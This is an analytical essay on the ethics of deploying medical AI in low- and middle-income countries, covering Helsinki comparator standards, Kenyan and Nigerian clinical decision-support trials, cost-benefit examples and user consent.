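The World Medical Association, which issues the Declaration of Helsinki, has changed its rule on comparators several times. *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research* records that the 2000 text required researchers to test a new method against "the best current" one, and allowed a placebo or no treatment only where no proven method existed. Mamdani (2004), in *The Helsinki Declaration, 2000, and ethics of human research in developing countries*, took this to mean the best care available anywhere, and summarised an article by Reidar Lie and colleagues that cited a more permissive "international consensus" against it. *Microbicides Development Programme* gives that claim some support, listing four sets of guidelines that contradicted the Declaration soon afterwards, from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in Britain, a US presidential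 commission, the UN AIDS programme and the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS).

In 2002 the Association relented and allowed a placebo for methodological reasons alone. Critics replied that scientific convenience cannot settle an ethical question, and the Association tightened the rule in 2008. The 2013 text requires comparison with the "best proven intervention". It makes exceptions if no proven intervention exists, or if there are compelling methodological reasons and participants run no additional risk of "serious or irreversible harm". The current text, from 2024, keeps the rule and both exceptions.

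Marouf and Esplin point out that the Declaration does not specify whether "best proven" means best in the world or best available locally. Under the first reading, the zidovudine placebo groups would break the present rule, because HIV infection in a newborn is serious and irreversible. Under the second, a sponsor could argue that there was no proven intervention to provide.

The 2016 CIOMS guidelines set a similar standard. Control groups should receive an "established effective intervention", which researchers may withhold only if they have compelling scientific reasons and doing so adds no more than a "minor increase above minimal risk". According to the commentary, ethicists still disagree about trials of cheaper treatments for countries that cannot afford the established one.

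Wendler, Emanuel and Lie (2004), in *The standard of care debate*, offer ethics committees a way to combine the two positions. A committee should require the best methods available worldwide unless whoever wants to provide less can show that the trial meets four conditions. The lower standard must be scientifically necessary, the research must be relevant to the host community, the community must stand to benefit enough, and neither the participants nor the community may end up worse off.

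These rules cover research, so they do not bind a developer who simply releases a chatbot. Van Kolfschooten, Parwani and Perehudoff (2026) note in *Accounting for EU external effects* that the Declaration has also been criticised for concentrating on drugs and leaving out AI tools. An approver can still borrow the approach of Wendler and colleagues, but scientific necessity has no obvious counterpart in an ordinary release, where the reasons for a lower standard are practical, such as cost or the lack of a network.

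### The best that could be provided

London named the two meanings of "standard of care" that had caused trouble in the zidovudine dispute. The *de facto* standard is the care people in a place receive, and the *de jure* standard is the care they should receive, according to expert judgement about which treatments work. Experts can make that judgement for one place or for the whole world, so the *de jure* standard can be local or global. The global *de jure* standard corresponds to the best proven comparator. London (2022), in *For the Common Good*, calls this global standard "fundamentally confused".

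London's earlier paper explains how experts should judge what people in a place ought to receive. A treatment that works in one setting depends on conditions there, and it counts as an option in a second setting if people could create and sustain working equivalents of those conditions. On this view, the practical obstacles to the long zidovudine course mattered as much as its price. For a frontier model, these conditions might include a mobile signal, good performance in the local language, a nurse who can check its advice, and a hospital within reach. If a district could have all of these at reasonable cost, the frontier model is part of the attainable comparator, whether or not anyone there uses it today.

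London notes that poor or oppressed groups often lack cheap and simple treatments because they are poor or oppressed. A sponsor who only had to match the care "available" to them now could take advantage of that, so requiring sponsors to match what is "attainable" with reasonable effort protects these groups. The separate requirement that the conditions be sustainable stops researchers from using poor patients to study treatments that only rich countries could keep providing.

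Benatar reaches a similar position without a formal framework. He argues that standards of care in a trial should not be impossible to achieve, but that researchers should not limit participants to the care their country provides if the project could achieve a much higher standard. This is more demanding than London's test in one respect, because a well-funded project may be able to give its own participants care that the country could never sustain for everyone.

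Critics often complain, fairly, that the attainable comparator is vague. Steel collects several definitions that could give different answers. In 1999 the Nuffield Council chose the standard that a country tries to provide nationally, which lets a government that attempts very little set a very low standard. In 2000 the UN AIDS programme preferred the highest level attainable in the country, and by 2021 it was using the package of prevention methods that the WHO recommends. Steel favours whatever a fair process for setting health priorities would choose, but concedes that few countries had such a process in the 1990s. The long zidovudine course was probably too expensive to qualify under this last definition.

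Marouf and Esplin propose a minimum that leaves less room for argument. They say control groups should always get the drugs on the WHO's list of essential medicines, and the sponsor should pay for any that are not readily available in the country. But the WHO adds a drug only after trials have shown that it works, so in the 1990s the list contained no HIV drugs and would not have helped the women in the zidovudine trials. AI changes much faster than medicine, so a list of essential AI systems would probably be out of date by the time it was published.

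### Women who went unscreened in India

A set of cervical cancer screening trials in India shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, with the US National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation, tested screening methods on some women and left control groups unscreened. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues object that effective screening already existed, and report that the trials lacked informed consent and escaped legal oversight. They treat the case as ethics dumping, moving a practice to a country with weaker protection because it would not be allowed at home.

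The women in the control groups lost nothing by the status quo comparator, because most Indian women were not getting screened anyway. They lost a great deal by the best proven comparator, since smear tests had been preventing deaths in rich countries for decades. London's test, the attainable comparator, would require smear tests for the control groups only if those districts could have set up and sustained them. Judging that requires more information about the districts, since smear tests need laboratories, trained readers and repeat visits. The trials included visual inspection with vinegar because it needs no laboratory.

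Benatar's test is harder to satisfy. The research teams were already screening large numbers of women, so they evidently had the means to screen more. They could answer that screening everybody would have left no unscreened group, and so no direct measure of the deaths that screening prevents. That is a real methodological reason, but because untreated cervical cancer kills, it would not be enough under the present Declaration if "best proven" means best proven anywhere in the world.

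Screening trials also have to follow women for years because the cancer develops slowly. A comparator that accurately reflects the care available in the country at the start may not do so by the end, when other women may be getting something better. An AI system that is better than the status quo when it is released can fall behind in the same way, probably sooner.

### AI or no care at all

Vota (2025) defends the status quo comparator in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, arguing that withholding generative AI from health systems in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) will soon be as hard to justify as withholding any other life-saving treatment. The WHO estimates that the world is short of 2.8 million physicians, and Vota thinks poor countries will never train enough. Vota also argues that AI has caught up with doctors at diagnosis, citing a Microsoft system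 that was four times as accurate as physicians and 20% cheaper. Vota concludes that the choice in many places is "between AI-assisted care and no care at all".

Vota's conclusion is narrower than the headline, since it makes deployment an obligation only where human expertise is scarce and AI "demonstrably outperforms available alternatives". Vota also wants systems adapted to local languages, diseases and beliefs. But the evidence Vota cites mostly compares AI with doctors, whom these settings lack. It does not show how a chatbot compares with a nurse, a pharmacist or a community health worker.

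"No care at all" is also less common than it sounds. In one of Vota's own examples, an AI system picks out likely tuberculosis cases from chest X-rays, while community health workers teach patients about the disease and support them through treatment. A place like this has an X-ray machine and staff, so the alternative to the AI might be the same staff with more training, or a doctor reading the images remotely. Some places do have none of this, and Vota's argument is strongest there, but an approver should find out which kind of place it is.

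It also matters who made the alternative scarce. London gives several reasons why people might be entitled to more than they have. Their government may have spent money it owed to their health on other things. Foreign companies may have contributed to the shortage, as drug companies did when they fought poor countries' attempts to obtain cheap generic medicines. Or the need may be so basic and so easy to meet that people who can help ought to, whatever caused it. With AI, the developer is sometimes the cause. If it has a better model and declines to offer it in a country, or never paid anyone to test its small model in Hausa, the lack of a better system there is partly its own doing, and it cannot cite that lack as though it were outside its control.

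Who is to blame for a missing clinic affects who should pay for something better, and whether "we can't afford it" is a valid reason for not providing it. It doesn't affect how many patients a given AI system would help. A mother with a sick child gains the same from good advice whether her government, a drug company or nobody is to blame.

A final question about Vota's argument is whether a better system could be supplied cheaply. Doctors take years to train and can each see only so many patients, whereas running an existing AI model for another user usually costs very little. The main expense may be the people who work with it. Chris Zielinski, a reader of Vota's piece, wrote that a trained human has to manage the AI because it cannot take responsibility for errors, and asked what the staffing benefit would be if a physician had to be present every time. The benefit depends on how many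 cases a supervisor can check in an hour and whether the supervisor has to be a physician.

### A chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone

The best cost figures come from education. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines a chatbot that teachers in Sierra Leone used through WhatsApp. Over 17 months, 469 teachers and head teachers sent it 40,350 queries, mostly for facts and explanations. The researchers searched a sample of the same queries on the local version of Google and compared the results.

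The chatbot did much better than web search. An average web page used 2,499 kilobytes of data, and an average chatbot reply used 0.8. At Sierra Leonean prices, the data for a thousand web pages cost $2.41, while a thousand chatbot replies cost $0.30, including the computing. Twenty-five teachers from around the world also rated answers without knowing where they came from. They found inaccurate information in 10% of the chatbot's answers and 31% of the web results.

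The survey suggests, though, that web search was not really the status quo, because most of the teachers could use it but seldom did. Only 3% used it daily for their teaching, and only a quarter used it at least once a month. More of them consulted books (69%) than the internet (37%), but the study did not compare the chatbot with books. These figures come from teachers who already had the chatbot, so some may have searched the web more before they had it.

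The web also did worse than it might have because each rater saw a single page, picked at random from the top five results. People usually look at several when they search. For 74% of the queries, at least one of the top five pages contained most of the main ideas in the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot's advantage was that it delivered the information in a short message. That is a real benefit over web search for someone with a small screen who pays by the megabyte, but it would be much smaller for a teacher with broadband and a laptop.

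The study also shows how quickly the attainable comparator can change. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the researchers confirmed at least three false statements in a sample of 100 replies, including a claim that English has no two-letter words. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, got all three right. The $0.30 is the newer model's price for a thousand replies. In 2023, the older model's price was $2.38, about the same as the web pages. An operator who kept the old model would still have matched or beaten web search, so anyone who checked only the status quo comparator would have missed that teachers were getting worse answers at nearly eight times the necessary price.

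Both models are long out of date. The chatbot also worked only in English, which nearly all the surveyed teachers spoke at home, and the Hausa results showed that a model that does well in English may be useless in another language. The teachers could judge an answer before using it in class, and Björkegren and colleagues warn against relying on AI for high-stakes decisions that nobody reviews.

Nearly all of the $0.30 goes on computing, which the operator pays for. The data for a thousand replies would cost the teachers less than a tenth of a cent. So the teachers can afford the chatbot only as long as somebody else pays the rest.

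### A thousand urgent referrals

Cost and reach determine what is attainable, as a hypothetical case shows. Each year, 1,000 people in a district need urgent referral to a hospital, and 400 of them reach care. With a small model that runs offline on health workers' phones, 500 would reach care. With a frontier model whose advice a nurse checks remotely, 700 would. The offline model would therefore help 100 more people reach care than the status quo, but 200 fewer than the supervised model.

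Suppose one patient in 50 needs urgent referral, so health workers have to use the system in 50,000 consultations a year. The local model costs 10 cents per consultation, or $5,000 a year, and the supervised system costs 50 cents, or $25,000. Most of the $25,000 would pay for the nurse and the connection, since the model may cost very little (about US$0.04 per patient in Kenya). The extra $20,000 would get 200 more people to care. That is $100 each, which is modest if many of them would otherwise die. If the developer, a donor or the health ministry can find the money, the supervised system is attainable, and choosing the local model saves $20,000 but means those 200 people don't get to care.

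The answer changes if $25,000 is all the money there is and four neighbouring districts have the same problem.

| System | Cost per district | Districts covered with $25,000 | Extra people who reach care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally run model | $5,000 | 5 | 500 |
| Supervised frontier model, 50 cents a consultation | $25,000 | 1 | 300 |
| Supervised frontier model, 25 cents a consultation | $12,500 | 2 | 600 |

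The supervised system helps three times as many extra people in each district, so on a fixed budget it does more good only if it costs less than three times as much. At 50 cents it costs five times as much, so the local model is the better use of the money. At 25 cents, which might be possible if the nurse checked only the doubtful cases, it would cost two and a half times as much and do more good than the local model. An approver therefore needs to know what makes up the 50 cents. If half of it is the developer's profit margin, the developer could make the supervised system the better use of the money by charging less.

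The choice of comparator depends on reach as well as price. If the mobile network covers only 60% of the people who need referral, the supervised system alone would get 580 of the 1,000 to care, because the other 400 would be no better off than now. The local model alone would get 500 to care. Using the supervised system where there is a signal and the local model elsewhere would get 620 to care, so the attainable comparator in this district combines the two. If the network covered less than a third of these people, the local model alone would do better than the supervised system alone.

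The example leaves out the people each system will send to hospital unnecessarily. An approver would have to count them, because they could take beds from patients who need them. The figures of 500 and 700 are also assumptions, and in a real district someone would have to measure them in the language patients speak.

Even if the supervised system is attainable, that alone does not justify refusing the local one. If the approver refuses, only 400 people will reach care unless the refusal leads somebody to provide the better system. Ignoring delay, the chance of that must be greater than one in three for refusal to be better than accepting the local model, with which 500 people would reach care. The approver should also consider whether accepting the local model would make the better one less likely, since a funder may regard the problem as solved. Refusal is easiest to defend when the developer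 already runs the supervised system in similar places and the extra cost is small, because the developer then has little reason to withdraw.

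## Checking that people are better off

Whichever comparator an approver chooses, local benefit can justify a lower standard only if people are better off with the AI system than without it. Developers usually offer other evidence, such as test scores, satisfied users or fewer mistakes. AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work at a chain of clinics in Kenya, has done well on several of these measures, but researchers have not been able to show that it makes patients healthier.

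### Fewer mistakes at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. In January 2025 Penda built a new version of AI Consult into its electronic records. When an officer finishes a section of the notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a warning. The officer must acknowledge a red warning before going on, but still makes every decision.

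*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics, where a random half of the clinicians had the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, read the notes from a sample of visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

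Getting this result required work with the clinicians as well as the software. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red warnings unresolved as those in the other group, for whom it ran in the background and showed nothing. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached the clinicians, appointed enthusiasts in each clinic, and showed everyone how they compared with their colleagues. By the end, 20% of visits in the tool group finished with an unresolved red warning, compared with 40% in the other group. The median visit took 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it.

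There are reasons to be careful with the error counts. When two physicians read the same notes, they agreed only modestly on whether there was an error (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29). The physicians saw only the clinicians' notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. OpenAI also paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the physicians. The measured fall in treatment errors was larger (19% and 22%) when two of OpenAI's models graded the notes instead. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians who work with an AI checker may learn to write notes that AI models rate highly.

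Penda also phoned patients about a week after their visits, and fewer than four in ten answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the tool group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Two patients whose cases Penda reviewed had died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have access to the tool. It was running in the background and had produced several red warnings that nobody saw. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access. The tool had recommended oxygen, but this was in the first month, when red warnings did not always appear, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. The reviewers thought the tool's advice might have prevented harm in both cases, and they found no case in which it had caused harm.

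### The randomised trial

The next study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured what happened to patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days and lost touch with fewer than 1% of them. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided, without knowing who had used the tool, whether each patient's treatment had failed. Failure meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a late referral or death.

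Before adjustment, treatment failed slightly more often in the tool group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than in the control group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But in the trial's main result, which was adjusted, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The two figures can differ in direction because the trial randomised officers rather than patients, and some clinics contributed many more patients to one group than to the other. A made-up example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

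| | With the tool | Failures | Without the tool | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 400 | 16 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 400 | 3 (0.75%) | 1,000 | 10 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 1,400 | 33 (2.4%) | 1,400 | 26 (1.9%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of the failures in each clinic, but it seems to do harm overall because most of its patients come from the clinic where failure is more common. The Penda trial had similar imbalances. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the tool group and 401 to the control group, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. The adjusted analysis in effect compares officers within the same clinic, and it also accounts for some officers having more failures than others with or without the tool.

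The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, although unlike the raw one it depends on a statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. These estimates give less support than independent ones would, because the method behind them pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all 16.

The interval excludes a halving of treatment failures, the effect the trial was designed to detect, but includes a 45% reduction and an 8% increase. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial did not settle whether the tool helps patients.

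### Better notes and unsafe alerts

The Kenyan physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. In the tool group, the odds that they considered the care appropriate were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But the specific decisions tracked in the trial changed little. Officers with the tool gave antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever, compared with 79% for officers without it, and were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition.

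The panel judged 42 of 1,000 red alerts to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, 11 of them clearly so, and 918 to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed only 195 alerts in full, and the panel thought their response was unjustified in 716 cases. Since so few alerts were bad, the officers' usual mistake was presumably to disregard good advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes an earlier safety study in 16 Kenyan clinics, which found that clinicians also followed bad advice. An AI model gave harmful advice in 7.8% of visits, and clinicians adopted it at least partly in 59% of those cases, though follow-up found that no patient had come to harm.

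Reviewers in the randomised trial did not attribute any death or hospital admission to the tool. Fourteen patients in the tool group died or were admitted to hospital, against 17 in the control group, but the interval around that comparison runs from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. By a standard rule of thumb, if an event does not occur among *n* people, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. For 4,693 patients, that upper limit is about 1 in 1,600, or some 250 serious harms a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The trial therefore rules out frequent serious harm but not rare harm.

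Running the model cost about US$0.04 per patient, or $16,000 a year across all of Penda's visits. These figures exclude the record system, the coaching and the clinicians' time. Patients in the tool group spent about $0.15 less on antibiotics, although the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

### Why fewer errors may not mean healthier patients

Physicians in the 2025 study found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. The two studies defined their terms differently, but most of the errors evidently did not cause harm that showed within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's investigators, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that get better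 by themselves. A child with a cold, for example, recovers whether or not the clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic.

Other errors matter only later. Untreated high blood pressure, for example, rarely does visible damage within 14 days. A correct judgement also helps only if somebody acts on it. The trial's officers classified about half of the adults they assessed as at risk of diabetes, but tested only 5% or 6% of that group, with or without the tool.

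The notes may also improve without the care improving. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. The study tested an AI model's feedback with 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each worker examined a patient and wrote a care plan, then read the feedback and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, then rated both versions of the plan without knowing which one had been revised.

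The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback helped them give better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that by only about one percentage point, which is indistinguishable from no change. It slightly reduced the number of missing medicines and slightly increased the number of useless tests. After the feedback, workers ordered anaemia tests for 14.5% of patients instead of 9.1%, but laboratory results showed that they missed almost exactly as many cases as before.

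Abaluck and colleagues then gave the notes for 59 patients to academic physicians who had never met the patients. These reviewers found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision. The physicians who had seen the same patients found a drop of only about 4 points, which could have been chance.

The academic reviewers may still have been right. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, though the physicians on the spot may have had a better idea of which patients would keep taking the drugs. The 59 cases were also not typical, since the researchers had picked patients with high or sharply changed harm ratings. But both Penda studies got their most favourable results from reviewers who only read notes, so an approver should discount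 those results somewhat.

### Newer models, other clinics and patients on their own

GPT-4o is now several generations old, and a current model would probably make fewer bad suggestions. How much this would help patients depends on whether the model was limiting the results. At Penda, bad advice was much less common than good advice that clinicians didn't follow. In Kano, the researchers also gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, which were more informative than the health worker's notes. This improved the feedback, but closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians'.

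Studies published since the trial do not settle the question. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, most of them newer than GPT-4o, with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. Written cases already contain the facts that a clinician would have to get from a patient. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) studied the answers that Nigerian health workers gave with and without ChatGPT-3.5, a much older model, but did not measure patient outcomes.

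Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might do more good in clinics with lower standards than Penda's, because there would be more errors to correct. That is plausible, but Penda was also unusually well equipped to make the tool work. It had used electronic records since 2017, it audited its clinicians regularly, and its managers could see which warnings each clinician had ignored. The small effect in the first month, before coaching began, is a better forecast for a clinic that receives only the software.

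Staff elsewhere may also trust the tool too much, and their review is a safeguard only if they can tell good advice from bad. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) recounts an earlier study in which community health workers in India often assumed that AI could not be wrong. Medical training does not remove the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians answered questions about skin conditions with help from a model that got some of the answers wrong. The model made them more accurate overall but also led them to accept some of its mistakes. In Kano, the health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were barely better than chance at picking the useful ones.

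The trial is even less informative about tools that patients use alone. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and prompted Njeri to check his heart. Njeri heard a murmur through a stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. A parent typing the same symptoms into a chatbot would probably not have measured the heart rate and could not have listened for the murmur.

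*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 adults in the United States a chatbot that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. Those who used the fuller versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident. The study did not measure participants' health, and all of them could presumably see a doctor afterwards, which someone in an underserved district may be unable to do.

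### When something is worse than nothing

A weak system is better than nothing if it only adds to what people have. People often defend weak systems this way, but the defence may not hold if the system changes what people do, or what others do for them.

The first danger is that a chatbot can delay care even when most of its advice is right. Suppose that 1,000 people in a district fall dangerously ill each year and that 400 of them would go to hospital without any prompting. A chatbot correctly tells 80% of the 1,000 to go to hospital and wrongly tells the rest to stay at home. Staying at home is easy, so everyone who is told to do so complies, and 80 of the 400 lose the care they would have had. The chatbot tells 480 of the other 600 to go to hospital, but going means paying for transport and missing work. If fewer than 80 of those 480, or one in six, make the journey, fewer people will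 reach hospital than before the chatbot arrived.

Neither Penda study could have detected delays in seeking care, because every patient had already come to a clinic. Such delays are mainly a risk of tools that people use at home, so approvers should not treat trials of tools for clinicians as evidence that the risk is small.

A system can also displace a service that works. AI Consult assisted clinical officers without replacing any of them, so its results do not support hiring fewer. If a health ministry closes a nurse's telephone line because a chatbot has opened, everyone who used to ring the nurse loses that option, and the line may be hard to reopen. Al-Ganad, Al-Shahdhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying medical AI in low-resource settings*, reviewed 44 studies and noted that many AI pilots struggle once their outside funding ends. If the chatbot closes after the nurse has left, patients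 will have neither service. Clinicians who rely on a tool may also gradually lose skills. At Penda, however, the share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% in the tool group, an early sign which suggests that clinicians were learning from the tool.

Finally, a system uses money and staff time that could have gone elsewhere. Four cents per patient is very little, but three extra minutes per visit, as in the 2025 study, would take up 20,000 hours a year at Penda, roughly the working time of ten clinicians. The later trial recorded a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may have been temporary. Some of the competing uses have better evidence. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which posting one additional physician to a public clinic improved patients' outcomes, though a physician costs far more than a chatbot. Text messages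 avoid that expense. *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* describes a Kenyan trial that sent them weekly to people starting HIV treatment. The drugs suppressed the virus in 57% of those who got the messages and 48% of those who did not.

### Which outcomes to measure

A deployer should measure whatever the system is supposed to change in people's lives, as directly as it can with the data available. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that the outcomes easiest to attribute to a model tend to matter least. Deaths matter most, but they are rare in primary care and have many causes. Researchers have tended to measure outcomes that matter less. Of the 11 studies reviewed in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, eight reported effects on clinicians and only five reported effects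 on patients.

Studies need more patients when the outcome they measure is rarer. The usual formula, with the Penda trial's own allowances, gives a sample of about 35,000 patients to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%. Bilal Mateen, another of the trial's investigators, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000. Studies of sicker patients need far fewer. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which an AI system read heart tracings and warned doctors about people at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. A deployer can likewise follow the patients most likely to be harmed, such as newborns and people with chest pain, instead of averaging results across thousands of patients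 with colds.

For a tool that helps clinicians, reasonable measures would be treatment failure after two weeks, hospital admissions, deaths, and whether some decisions match the result of a laboratory test. The Kano study shows how to make that comparison cheaply. Testing everyone with the relevant symptoms reveals the cases that clinicians missed, which never appear in their notes. The deployer should also record how often staff ignore good advice and how often they follow bad advice, because the two problems have different remedies.

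For a tool that people use at home, the main outcome should be how many seriously ill people reach care, and how quickly. The deployer has to measure this across everyone in the area, not only users who reply to a survey, because someone who stayed at home and died will not reply. It should also check whether people have stopped using another service.

Satisfaction is a poor substitute for these checks. Every clinician who answered Penda's survey about the tool thought it had improved their care, and so did nearly all the health workers in Kano. Patients can be misled as well. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Some patients apparently wanted a prescription and were satisfied once they had one.

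### When waiting costs more than it saves

Good evidence takes time to collect, and people who could have benefited from an AI system go without it in the meantime. Whether to wait depends on how likely the system is to help, how much harm it could do, and how long the study would take.

Suppose a system would either bring 100 more people to care each year or keep 100 people a year from getting it, and an approver thinks it has an 80% chance of helping. The approver is planning for five years and could release the system everywhere and never check, wait a year for a trial elsewhere, or give it to a random half of the clinics for a year and then extend or withdraw it depending on the result.

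| Choice | If the system helps | If it harms | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everywhere, no checks | +500 | −500 | +300 |
| Wait a year for a trial elsewhere | +400 | 0 | +320 |
| Release to half the clinics, then decide | +450 | −50 | +350 |

Releasing to half the clinics is best here, and remains best as long as the chance of helping is between 50% and 90%. Below 50% it is better to wait, and above 90% the harm from delay in the other clinics outweighs the value of the information. These thresholds assume that the trial's result is correct, that the developer can withdraw the system, and that a person harmed matters as much as a person helped. An approver who requires a margin of benefit over harm would wait more often.

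If the system is released everywhere, without a comparison group, the approver may not be able to tell from the results whether it works, as the unexplained fall in HIV transmission at the Bangkok hospitals showed. But a comparison group also carries risks for the people in it, such as the young adult with chest pain, who died in one.

For AI Consult at Penda, the case for waiting is weak. Someone who began with no opinion either way and accepts the adjustment should conclude from the trial that there is roughly a 93% chance that the tool reduces treatment failures. The results from Kano are a reason to lower that estimate. But the likely harm is small, and enrolling 139,000 patients at the first trial's pace would take more than three years. If the best estimate is right, withholding the tool from all of Penda's patients for that long would lead to about 6,000 more treatment failures, mostly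 lingering symptoms and return visits, not deaths.

A Hausa chatbot for parents is a very different case. Nobody is there to catch its mistakes, it could lead parents to keep sick children at home, and small models have done so badly in Hausa that an approver has little reason to put the chance of benefit above one half. Gabriel and colleagues found the collapse in Hausa scores with only 12 questions in each language. For the first test the chatbot needs, a developer could ask a model several hundred questions and have clinicians who speak Hausa check the answers within a month. Even if the chatbot turned out to be good, waiting a month would mean losing a twelfth of one year's benefit.

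## Consent by users, clinicians and governments

A developer whose chatbot works worse in Hausa than in English may tell its critics that nobody has to use it. This argument holds only if users know what they are accepting and can refuse it, and it covers only harm to the users themselves. Within those limits it has some merit, because people are entitled to take risks with their own health, and a parent in a remote district usually knows the family's options better than an official in the capital does.

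### What a user has to know

In medical ethics, a person's consent is valid if they were told the relevant facts, understood them and were free to refuse. The European Union's AI Act sets a similar standard for people who take part in real-world tests of AI systems. They must first be told everything relevant to their decision, and their consent must be "freely given, specific, unambiguous and voluntary", according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. This standard does not cover people who use a product already on sale.

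The randomised trial at Penda by Agweyu and colleagues came close to this standard. Research assistants told patients about the AI tool before the consultation and asked for written consent. Patients aged 12 to 18 gave their own agreement alongside a guardian's. Of 10,913 eligible patients, 322 (3%) declined, so people could evidently refuse. The number of reluctant patients was probably higher, because the researchers had already classed anyone unwilling to take follow-up calls as ineligible. The trial also excluded people who needed emergency care or whose mental state prevented them from consenting, but an ordinary release would reach both groups.

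In Penda's earlier study, patients signed only the clinics' general form, which let researchers use their records without names and phone them afterwards. The ethics committee saw no need for a separate form, because the research did not change the care patients would receive during the rollout. That reasoning is fair for the research, but the consent Korom and colleagues describe covered records and phone calls, not whether an AI model could check the clinician's work. The researchers excluded from their analysis the 22% of eligible visits in which the patient had not agreed to the form. Refusing the form presumably did not switch off the tool, since Penda had assigned it to clinicians rather than to patients.

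Ethicists disagree about how much patients should be told about the use of AI in their care. Zhou and Gattinger (2024), in *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech*, think respect for autonomy requires the consent process to cover AI, though they cite research suggesting that patients' fears or overconfidence complicate the conversation. Clinicians do not ask permission before opening a textbook, and AI Consult left every decision to Penda's clinicians, so the case for a separate consent form there is fairly weak. The case is much stronger for a chatbot that a parent uses alone.

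Public chatbots commonly carry a warning that AI can make mistakes. That warning is true in every language, so it leaves out the fact Hausa speakers most need, which is that small models with good English scores gave poor medical answers in Hausa. A more useful notice would include whether anyone had tested the chatbot in Hausa, what they found, and advice to ask a nurse first if possible. The developer would have to provide it as speech for people who cannot read.

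Better disclosure can also increase the good a system does. Suppose 1,000 families in a district each have one sick child, and only 400 of them can ring a nurse. As in the earlier example, the chatbot is right 80 times in 100 about whether a child needs a hospital, a nurse is right 95 times, and a parent who guesses is right 60 times. If a clear notice persuades the 400 to keep ringing the nurse, the other 600 get 120 more right answers by using the chatbot than by guessing. If the notice is vague and all 1,000 families use the chatbot, the 400 get 60 fewer right answers, which halves the net gain to 60.

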